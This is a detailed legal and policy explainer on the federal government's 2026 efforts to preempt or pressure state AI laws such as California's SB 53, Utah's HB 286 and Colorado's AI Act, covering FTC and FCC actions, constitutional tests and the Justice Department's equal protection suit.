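The order gave the FTC 90 days to produce a policy statement (Moriarty, Tech Policy Press, 2026), but the FTC produced only a proposal, sixteen weeks late. On July 1, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The comment period ended on July 31, and Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as "proposed" at the end of November.

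The statement relies on the FTC Act's ban on deception. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Customers expect an AI system to try to answer accurately, partly because of what companies tell them about it.
2. A company that distorts the system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim may be deceiving those customers, which would violate the FTC Act.
3. A state law that pushes companies to distort answers in this way conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
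4. Federal law displaces the state law as far as the two conflict.

The second step is reasonable for a company acting on its own. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue companies whose systems serve hidden objectives instead of what users request or reasonably expect. The argument is weaker when applied to state law, because the deception depends on secrecy. A company could announce that it adjusts its model to comply with a state's discrimination law, and customers would then know about the adjustment even if they disliked it.

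The FTC also had trouble finding a state law to use as an example. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI Act "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law implicitly overrides such an act where the two conflict. But Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks before the announcement. The frontier safety laws would be poor examples because they don't regulate a model's answers.

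The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC in comments that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would mainly announce how the FTC reads the statute. A state could keep enforcing its law until a court agreed with the FTC.

The order directs the chairman of the FCC, which regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This provision bears more directly on frontier developers because it targets the kind of duty that SB 53 imposes. The FCC has 90 days to begin, but that period starts only when the Commerce Department identifies the onerous state laws, so the commission has apparently not missed any deadline.

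A federal reporting standard would not necessarily reduce reporting. If the FCC had the authority to write one, and made it strict enough for California to accept in place of its own incident-reporting rules, companies could file one kind of report. A much weaker standard would lead to a dispute over whether it preempted California's rules.

### Does the order exempt child safety laws?

Only in part. Section 8 told two White House advisers to prepare legislation that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. They did so in March 2026 (see "Why has Congress not overridden the state laws?"). The order said their proposal should leave several kinds of lawful state rules alone:

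- child safety protections;
- rules on computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics that the administration might choose later.

These exemptions limit what the White House may ask Congress to do, but the order's sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list and broadband money do not repeat them. According to the Associated Press, the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but the order does not guarantee this. This soon mattered in Utah, where the White House opposed a bill that combined child protection with safety rules for frontier developers.

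### Did the order stop states from passing AI laws?

The order did not generally stop state AI laws. Six months after the order, the Associated Press reported that states were "forging ahead" with rules on how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI and how developers should prevent catastrophes. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In December 2026, CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, also said state AI regulation was expanding, with interest from both parties.

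Illinois is the clearest case of a state ignoring the threat. Legislators there passed the state's frontier safety bill almost unanimously, with most Republicans supporting a law of the kind the president opposed. When the Associated Press asked about Trump's threats, the sponsor, Democratic state Senator Mary Edly-Allen, replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, while Illinois was still waiting to learn what would happen to its remaining broadband money.

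By Brennen's count, states enacted somewhat fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and ten fewer states passed any. The order may have discouraged some legislators, but these counts can't separate its effect from other possible causes. Four legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten states. Deepfake laws also made up nearly half of MultiState's total for 2025, and a state that has passed one doesn't need to pass it again.

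The Associated Press found that legislators had also moved from broad bills, such as those holding developers responsible for biased systems, to more targeted ones. But it attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked the broad bills because they seemed too onerous for the industry. Some of those vetoes, including Newsom's veto of SB 1047, came before the order.

### Why did New York and Colorado weaken their laws?

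New York and Colorado each replaced an AI law with a weaker one after the order, but in both states the pressure to do so began before the order was issued.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, once legislators had agreed to replace the act's text with something close to SB 53. She could have vetoed the bill if the order had deterred her. Her stated objection was to the drafting, and companies had already had six months to lobby her before the order appeared.

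The order may still have strengthened her negotiating position, because a law modeled on California's is easier to defend against the complaint that every state has different rules. But large developers also preferred to follow one set of rules, and her own objection favored that too. The evidence doesn't show that the order changed the outcome.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis complained about the state's AI Act when he signed it in 2024. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start to June 2026 after failing to agree on how to change it. So the problems with the law and the business campaign against it were well established before Trump signed the order in December.

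Colorado's replacement law, which Governor Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on notifying people about automated decisions. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast points out that Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. The state would probably have narrowed the law anyway, since the old version was about to take effect and Polis disliked it. The federal case may have affected the timing or the terms, and it is the closest the order has come to changing an existing law.

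### How did the White House help stop a bill in Utah?

In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclosed problems. A House committee supported it unanimously.

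On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) says the White House is "categorically opposed" to the bill and considers it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

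The memo does not identify anything wrong with the bill, so Fiefia had nothing specific to change in search of a compromise. It also doesn't mention the December order, a lawsuit or broadband money. The Republican White House was putting political pressure on legislators from its own party.

Later that month, Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reported that the House had "circled" the bill, which put it on hold. Two accounts agree that the bill did not become law but differ on how it ended. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the state Senate, while Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) says Fiefia withdrew it.

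The White House was very likely a major reason the bill failed. The bill had been doing well until the memo, then did badly. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center in Utah, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). McKay's group wanted more protection for children, so she had a reason to blame the White House. But Utah bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing in the same session, which supports her account because it suggests that legislators had not simply lost interest in regulating AI.

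Companies may also have lobbied against the bill, and many bills that pass a committee unanimously still fail. How much the December order contributed is also hard to know. It gave the memo more weight by making state AI laws a presidential priority, but the White House could have sent the same memo without the order.

The pressure annoyed some of the president's allies. Republican legislators from several states said in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" by officials who pressed states to abandon such bills, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). They argued that state efforts to reduce the risks from leading AI labs fit conservative principles. Supporters of AI safety in Utah put up billboards attacking David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser.

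Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the White House had also discussed AI bills with officials in two other Republican states, Nebraska and Tennessee. The bills initially resembled the transparency laws in California and New York. Nebraska's, from Republican state Senator Tanya Storer, covered how AI developers manage risk. A source told Axios that the bills came up in broader conversations about the president's priorities, and a White House official said the administration was "eager to work with partners".

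Neither state had enacted a frontier safety law by late October. The White House is less clearly the cause than it was in Utah, because it did not publicly demand that legislators kill a particular bill, and they may have had their own objections. Still, all three states with frontier safety laws have Democratic governors and legislatures. The White House has more influence over legislators from the president's party, who may want his support in their next election.

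### Will Utah try again?

Later in 2026, after opposing the White House, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, and he will move to the Utah Senate in January. On December 1, at a conference in Washington, he said he planned to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. He argued that states have had to act because Congress has not, though he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

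The next version of the Utah bill could be stricter than the one the White House called unfixable. Fiefia said that Utah legislators were considering whether to require independent audits, and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. He thought the public strongly supported mandatory audits, but legislators did not want to expand the state government to carry them out.

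He may also have more help from the governor. In September, days after Trump wrote that AI needs no guardrail except a smart president, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protections (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026). These were two of the main duties in Fiefia's bill. Cox agreed with Trump on the need for a federal standard, but he wanted Congress to create a more demanding one.

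## Can the federal government override state AI laws without Congress?

The federal government probably can't override the frontier safety laws without Congress, though a court could strike down parts of them. The administration and its allies can argue that federal law preempts the state laws, that they burden interstate commerce, or that they force companies to speak. They can also try to attach conditions to federal grants. The speech argument is the most dangerous for SB 53, and it mainly threatens one of the law's duties. (The Justice Department has also made an equal protection claim, covered in "What happened when the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law?")

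Alan Butler, who heads the civil liberties group EPIC, wrote soon after the December 2025 order that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", Broadband Breakfast reported. He is right that a president cannot do this alone, but the administration can still ask a judge to find a state law unconstitutional. The outcome would depend largely on how courts apply each test.

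### Can a policy of not regulating preempt state law?

Courts recognize three forms of preemption:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces, as it did for Nutrition Facts panels.
- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. The radiation safety of nuclear power plants is the usual example.
- Conflict preemption: a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

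No federal statute expressly displaces SB 53, and Congress has passed too little AI legislation to occupy the field. A developer can also publish a safety framework without breaking any federal law.

The remaining argument is obstacle preemption, in which courts ask whether a state law obstructs the purposes of Congress. The administration could say that SB 53 obstructs a national policy of minimal regulation, but that policy comes from an executive order. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

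Two Supreme Court cases show how much preemption depends on whether an agency has issued a rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Transportation Department had issued a safety regulation that deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court held that the regulation preempted a lawsuit claiming a car should have had an airbag. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards on boat motors and decided against it. The Court unanimously let a victim's family sue the manufacturer under state law.

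Federal policy on frontier safety resembles the Coast Guard's decision. To override state law as in the carmakers' case, the administration would have to use its authority under a statute to issue a regulation that deliberately left safety methods to developers.

The administration's best precedent for overriding state law without a statute is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. That was also a California disclosure law, and no statute preempted it. The administration could argue that competition with China is foreign policy too.

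But the president has made no comparable agreement with another country about AI safety disclosures. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a president's memorandum override Texas's criminal procedure, even though it was meant to carry out US treaty obligations. If a general wish to stay ahead of China were enough, a president could displace state laws on almost any important industry.

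Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a blog essay critical of the December order, reaches the same conclusion on separation-of-powers grounds. It argues that Congress decides when the country needs a uniform rule, and that the Justice Department's power to sue doesn't include the power to make the law it sues under.

### What could the FCC and FTC preempt?

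A federal regulation can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. This requirement is a serious problem for the national reporting standard that the order directs the FCC to consider.

The FCC gets its main powers from the Communications Act of 1934, which covers communication by wire and radio. Those powers don't extend to every business that people reach over the internet. The FCC doesn't regulate banks, for example, though people bank online. It has little power even over "information services", which process or store information instead of simply transmitting it. A chatbot looks much more like an information service than a telephone line.

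The FCC has already lost a similar case. In 2018 it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and tried to stop states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had said it lacked the authority to impose such rules itself, and the court held that without that authority it could not bar states from imposing them. California's net neutrality law later survived a court challenge.

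The FCC's position has since become harder to defend. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the FCC would have to persuade a court that the Communications Act of 1934 covers safety reports on AI models. The FCC does have express power to remove state barriers to telecommunications service. That power might help it against a state law that interfered with the AI a phone company uses to run its network, but SB 53 doesn't do that.

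The FTC clearly has authority over deception by AI companies, but the FTC Act contains no general preemption clause, and states have enforced their own consumer laws alongside it for decades. A formal FTC rule can displace a state law that conflicts with it, so EPIC's objection that the agency can't preempt state law at all is slightly too broad. However, the FTC has proposed only a policy statement, which doesn't have the force of law.

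Judges have been skeptical when agencies simply announce that federal law overrides state law. The Food and Drug Administration once declared in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of drug labels blocked lawsuits under state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight, partly because the agency had not let the states comment on it first. The FTC, by contrast, has asked for comments.

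The FTC's proposal claims preemption only "to the extent" that a state law conflicts with federal regulation, so a court would still have to find a conflict. That would be hard with SB 53, which bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk and so supports the federal rule against deception.

### Does SB 53 burden interstate commerce too much?

David Sacks suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws through its power over interstate commerce, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*. John Bergmayer of the technology policy nonprofit Public Knowledge replied that "States are, in fact, allowed to regulate interstate commerce" and do so all the time. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so without a statute the administration has to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that courts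 have inferred from that power.

Courts apply the dormant Commerce Clause in three ways. They almost always strike down laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. They also strike down some laws that control business in other states, especially prices. And they sometimes weigh an evenhanded law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits.

The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted a grower to pack his cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know where they came from. To comply, the grower would have needed a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower and said that courts should uphold an evenhanded law unless its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

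*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such cases harder to win. California, which gets nearly all its pork from other states, had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The producers said complying would raise costs by 9.2 percent, or about $290 million to $350 million. They conceded that the law didn't discriminate, and the Court unanimously rejected their broad theory that a state may not affect business elsewhere, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority*.

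Three justices, Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against the welfare of pigs. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan kept the *Pike* test but found the burden on interstate commerce too small. The other four would have let the producers continue their case. If the justices kept to those views, a challenger relying on *Pike* would need Sotomayor or Kagan as a fifth vote.

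The most useful defense of the federal position comes from a group that represents AI startups. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a legal memo, advises that after the pork case a challenger must show more than compliance costs. It considers a state law most vulnerable if:

- a company can't escape it by leaving the state's market;
- a company can't make one version of its product for that state and another for everyone else;
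- a company can't pass the cost on to its customers;
- the burden falls more heavily on consumers in other states.

The memo slightly overstates what the pork case settled. It treats the finding that the burden was too small as the opinion of the Court, but only four justices joined that part. Barrett, whose vote decided the case, thought the producers had described a substantial burden.

SB 53 easily passes the discrimination test, since it treats California companies like any others and several of the companies it covers are based there. A challenger's best argument is that the law reaches conduct outside California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing it uses, regardless of where, and covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. A developer that trained a model in Texas and never sold it in California might still have to send California summaries of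 its risks. The memo describes state control of out-of-state development and testing as legally doubtful, particularly when the effects inside the state are small. A developer that delayed a model because of its framework would also probably delay it for customers outside California.

California would answer that the effects are not small, because a model that helped someone release a biological weapon could kill Californians no matter where the developer had trained it. The law also leaves the important choices to the company, which writes its own framework and can change it. The costs are modest, at no more than 6 percent of revenue in the earlier example of a large developer complying with all three states' laws.

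California has the stronger argument. Even the 6 percent estimate includes the Illinois audit, and the pork producers lost with a larger estimate. A federal judge in California has also dismissed a claim that the state's climate disclosure laws regulate too much outside its borders, although those laws cover large companies' out-of-state emissions too (*Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). That ruling doesn't bind other courts. A developer with no real connection to California might still win an exemption for itself, but the law would remain in force for the companies that matter most.

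The Harvard Law Review essay adds that online companies can now adapt their services to each state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a judge struck down a New York internet law partly because websites couldn't tell where their readers were. The Supreme Court recognized how much the technology had changed when it upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites in 2025. This reasoning works well for a chatbot's features but less well for training, which a developer can't repeat for each state. California's proposed "speed limits" on AI development would therefore face a much more serious challenge than SB 53.

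### Can a state make developers publish safety information?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have this protection too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that courts use for compelled disclosures:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
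| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures; judges disagree about how many | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

States rarely win under strict scrutiny and usually win under *Zauderer*, so the choice of test often decides the case. That choice has become harder to predict since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required crisis pregnancy centers to provide, because the notices concerned abortion, a controversial subject.

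The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since blocked several California disclosure laws. One made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. California argued that it only wanted to know about company policies. The court replied that writing a belief into a policy doesn't make it commercial speech, because otherwise almost anything a business had to reveal about itself would be commercial speech (The Volokh Conspiracy). Another law made online services assess the risk that children would see harmful content, and the court objected to making businesses give opinions on that risk.

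In the most important recent ruling, on November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided a challenge to two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It considered this information useful to investors and compared it to "product warnings in capital markets". But it blocked the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and all required reports on climate-related financial risk. The panel said those reports made companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question".

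The ruling was preliminary and further review is possible, but it offers a rough guide to SB 53. No court has ruled on the AI law, so the last column is an estimate:

| SB 53 duty | Closest comparison | How safe it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Reports of a company's own emissions | Fairly safe |
| Publish a safety framework | A company's own practices, mixed with judgments about danger | Probably safe |
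| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Climate risk reports | Most exposed |
| Report incidents confidentially to the state | None in the climate case; these are facts for officials, not the public | Fairly safe |

A company challenging the risk summaries would argue that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and that California forces even a skeptical developer to discuss its product in those terms. The state chose the category of "catastrophic risk", just as it chose the categories in the social media law. It could instead collect the information confidentially, as it already does for internal risks. That alternative would make it very hard for the requirement to survive strict scrutiny, even though preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest.

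California would reply that developers describe their own products and tests, and are free to conclude that the risk is low. Whether a model can help somebody build a weapon is a technical question, not a political one like the definition of hate speech. Customers and investors have obvious reasons to want the answer. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's conduct, as the Midas Project tried to do when it accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. The law allows companies to redact trade secrets, which LawAI considers a safety valve.

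SB 53 would probably survive on this argument if a court treated the summaries as commercial speech, though California would still need evidence that publishing them makes people safer. In the climate case, the judges credited studies that found mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Nobody can have comparable evidence for SB 53 yet, because it has been in force for less than a year.

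### The pending case on training data

A case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may settle more of this. It challenges a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a model. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He saw "nothing political" in a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on particular medical data.

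Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and said that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually, though not a likelihood. The company appealed. It made its case to the Ninth Circuit on November 18, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the publication duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law could all be at risk if the court adopted strict scrutiny for AI disclosures in general. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, expects the state to win but worries that repeated lawsuits could leave such laws suspended while models improve. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that governments should have more room to require transparency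 because the companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work.

A broad victory for xAI would also restrict the federal government, because the First Amendment applies to Congress and federal agencies. The national reporting standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider would face the same test as SB 53, so using this First Amendment argument against state disclosure laws would make the federal standard harder for the administration to defend.

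A company would probably also have to bring the case. The free speech rights at stake belong to developers, and courts have been reluctant to let the federal government sue over other people's constitutional rights unless a statute allows it. In August 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

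The judge refused to block the Minnesota law but did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. One main reason for the refusal was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. A developer that now asked for an emergency order against SB 53 would have to explain a much longer delay.

### Can agencies attach new conditions to federal grants?

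Congress often pays states to do things it can't order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said such conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear enough that states know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require states to do anything unconstitutional. The financial pressure also can't be so strong that it compels states to accept.

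South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), by contrast, states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, could have lost all their federal Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. The Court called this "a gun to the head" and ruled that Congress couldn't take away the existing funds.

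California would have a weak coercion argument against the December order's broadband condition, because an equal share of the unspent money would be only about 0.1 percent of the state's budget. Its arguments about notice and authority are stronger.

Congress created the broadband program without mentioning AI laws, and states planned their networks under those terms. The Supreme Court has warned since 1981 against surprising states with new conditions after they have accepted federal money. The administration could reasonably answer that it hasn't yet released the non-deployment funds, so a state would know about the AI condition before taking them. It could also point out that the statute gives the agency running the program some discretion over what the money may pay for.

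But choosing what a grant pays for is different from choosing which laws a state may have on another subject. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order that withheld grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized the condition. That court covers California, and its reasoning closely fits the broadband grants. Congress also had a chance to add an AI condition in July 2025, when the Senate removed the moratorium, which was tied to broadband funding.

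The link to the program's purpose is weak too. According to the order, a patchwork of AI laws threatens the growth of applications that need fast networks. It is difficult to see how a duty to report dangerous incidents to California's emergency office would prevent a rural household from getting internet access, though a very strict AI law could perhaps reduce demand for broadband.

An agency that funds AI research under a statute giving it wide discretion could more plausibly argue that state AI laws affect its program. It would still need to show that its discretion extends to conditioning grants on a state's AI laws, announce the condition before a state accepted the grant, and explain how SB 53 interferes with the research.

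## What happened when the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law?

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit and asked a federal court to strike down Colorado's 2024 AI Act. This was the department's first court challenge to a state AI law. Twenty days later, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. No judge has ruled on the department's argument.

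### The 2024 act

Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. This definition would have included a program that ranked job applicants but not one that recommended films.

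The act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" and disfavors people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. Lowering women's scores because they are women is differential treatment. Because the definition also covered impact, a company could break the rule without meaning to, for example by using a program that ignores sex but still rejects far more women than men.

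Colorado's law required AI developers, and the businesses that used their systems, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of discrimination by those systems. Developers had to publish how they managed those risks. Larger businesses using the systems had to adopt a risk policy and assess each system at least once a year. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

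One exception to the rule, which became important in court, allowed companies to use AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Colorado's leaders doubted the act from the start, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes them at length. A month after Governor Jared Polis signed it, he, Attorney General Philip Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. That August, Weiser called it "really problematic," and a special session postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Weiser's criticism helped anyone who sued, because as attorney general he would have had to defend the act in court.

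### How the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in Denver on April 9, 2026. It said that its chatbot, Grok, was a high-risk system because employers could use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers could use it to process documents. Its main argument was that the act would force it to change Grok's answers to match the state's views on racial justice, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that the act was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the Fourteenth Amendment that prohibits states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws".

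The equal protection claim allowed the Justice Department to join the case. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government has a right to join such a case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department asked to join on April 24. Weiser didn't object, and the judge agreed the same day.

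Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide the department's claim into two parts. It argued that the act compelled developers to discriminate, and that it also allowed them to discriminate for the sake of diversity. The argument about compulsion went roughly like this:

1. The act makes companies liable for unequal outcomes that they never intended.
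2. To protect themselves, they have to track their systems' results by race and sex.
3. When the results differ between groups, they have to adjust the system until the difference shrinks.
4. The state is therefore pressing companies to treat people differently because of race and sex.

The department says in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Its argument depends on pressure from the state because the Equal Protection Clause restricts states, not private companies.

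The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the department also argued that the act jeopardized the country's position as "the global AI leader". That is a policy objection, and harm to industry does not by itself make a law unconstitutional.

### How strong was the equal protection argument?

Suppose a hiring program selects 50 percent of men for interviews but only 30 percent of women. The employer finds that the program penalizes gaps in employment, which are more common among women because more of them take time off to raise children. The employer could remove the penalty for everyone, or keep it and lower the passing score for women.

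The department's argument fits the lower passing score, which treats two applicants with the same result differently because of sex. But in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, so an employer couldn't lawfully have used that method to comply with Colorado's act. An employer that ignores gaps for everyone has to look at results by sex, but then applies the same rule to each applicant.

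The text of the act also helped Colorado. It covered only "unlawful" differences, so the state could argue that it was making companies look for discrimination that other laws already prohibited. The diversity exception only allowed expanding a pool of people, for example by advertising a job to more women. It didn't let an employer choose a less qualified candidate from that pool. The Justice Department (2026) left out this limit when it called the exception a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms".

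The department still had a reasonable point about incentives. An employer often can't tell why a complex model favors one group. If it faced a vague duty and a $20,000 penalty, it might adjust the outputs until the groups' results matched. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 2015, when it allowed housing discrimination claims based on unequal effects but warned against pushing companies into racial quotas.

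The case would probably have depended on whether a duty to check outcomes by race is a racial classification. If it is, Colorado would have needed a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and states usually have to support such laws with evidence of specific past discrimination. xAI pointed out that the legislature had made no findings about algorithmic discrimination. If it isn't, Colorado would have needed only a rational basis for the law, which is easy to show.

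The Supreme Court has not settled this question, though Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in 2009 that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would eventually come. A court that accepted the department's whole argument would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which has restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since 1971. The administration might welcome that, since Trump had already told agencies to give low priority to cases about such effects.

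### Colorado's response

Colorado has never answered the equal protection argument in court. Weiser's office declined to comment on it, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Weiser instead agreed to pause the case, and on April 27 a magistrate judge ordered him not to start any investigation or enforcement under the act, or under any replacement that legislators passed that session.

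When xAI sued on April 9, it said that legislators had not introduced a bill to amend the act that session. Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the 2024 act, also sponsored the new one, along with several Republicans.

### What changed for a rejected job applicant

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "algorithmic discrimination", the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

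Suppose Elena applies for a bookkeeping job at a Denver company with 300 employees. A program scores each application out of 100, and the company rejects everyone below 60. Elena gets 54, partly because the program has the wrong end date for her last job and partly because it penalizes the years she spent raising children.

| Elena's situation | 2024 act, if it had taken effect | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
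| Before the company uses the program | The company adopts a risk policy and assesses the program for discrimination every year | No such duty |
| When she applies | The company tells her that it uses AI in the decision | Same; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After the rejection | The company gives its main reasons and explains how AI contributed | Within 30 days, the company describes the decision and the program's role, and tells her how to ask for more |
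| The wrong date | She can correct it | Same |
| Human review | She can appeal to a person, if technically feasible | A trained person with power to reverse the decision reviews it, if commercially reasonable |
| The program disadvantages women | The company takes reasonable care to prevent this, and tells the attorney general if it discovers discrimination | No specific duty to check or report; ordinary discrimination law applies |
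| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the problem |

Both laws would help Elena with the wrong date. The new act is more specific about human review. The reviewer must consider the original evidence, such as her application, and may not simply defer to the score. But a company that rejects thousands of people could argue that reviewing every rejection isn't commercially reasonable. Elena also has a right to correct only the facts behind the score, not the score itself.

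The new act does much less about the penalty for raising children. An explanation of Elena's own rejection can't show her that the program rejects women more often than men. She would need the results for all applicants. The 2024 act would have required the company to examine such results before she applied.

Elena can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and the company can't use the fact that a program made the decision as a defense. The new act divides fault between the company and the program's developer, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. But these protections help Elena only if she suspects discrimination. For unequal outcomes, Colorado has largely replaced rules meant to prevent harm with liability after it occurs, which is the approach the administration prefers.

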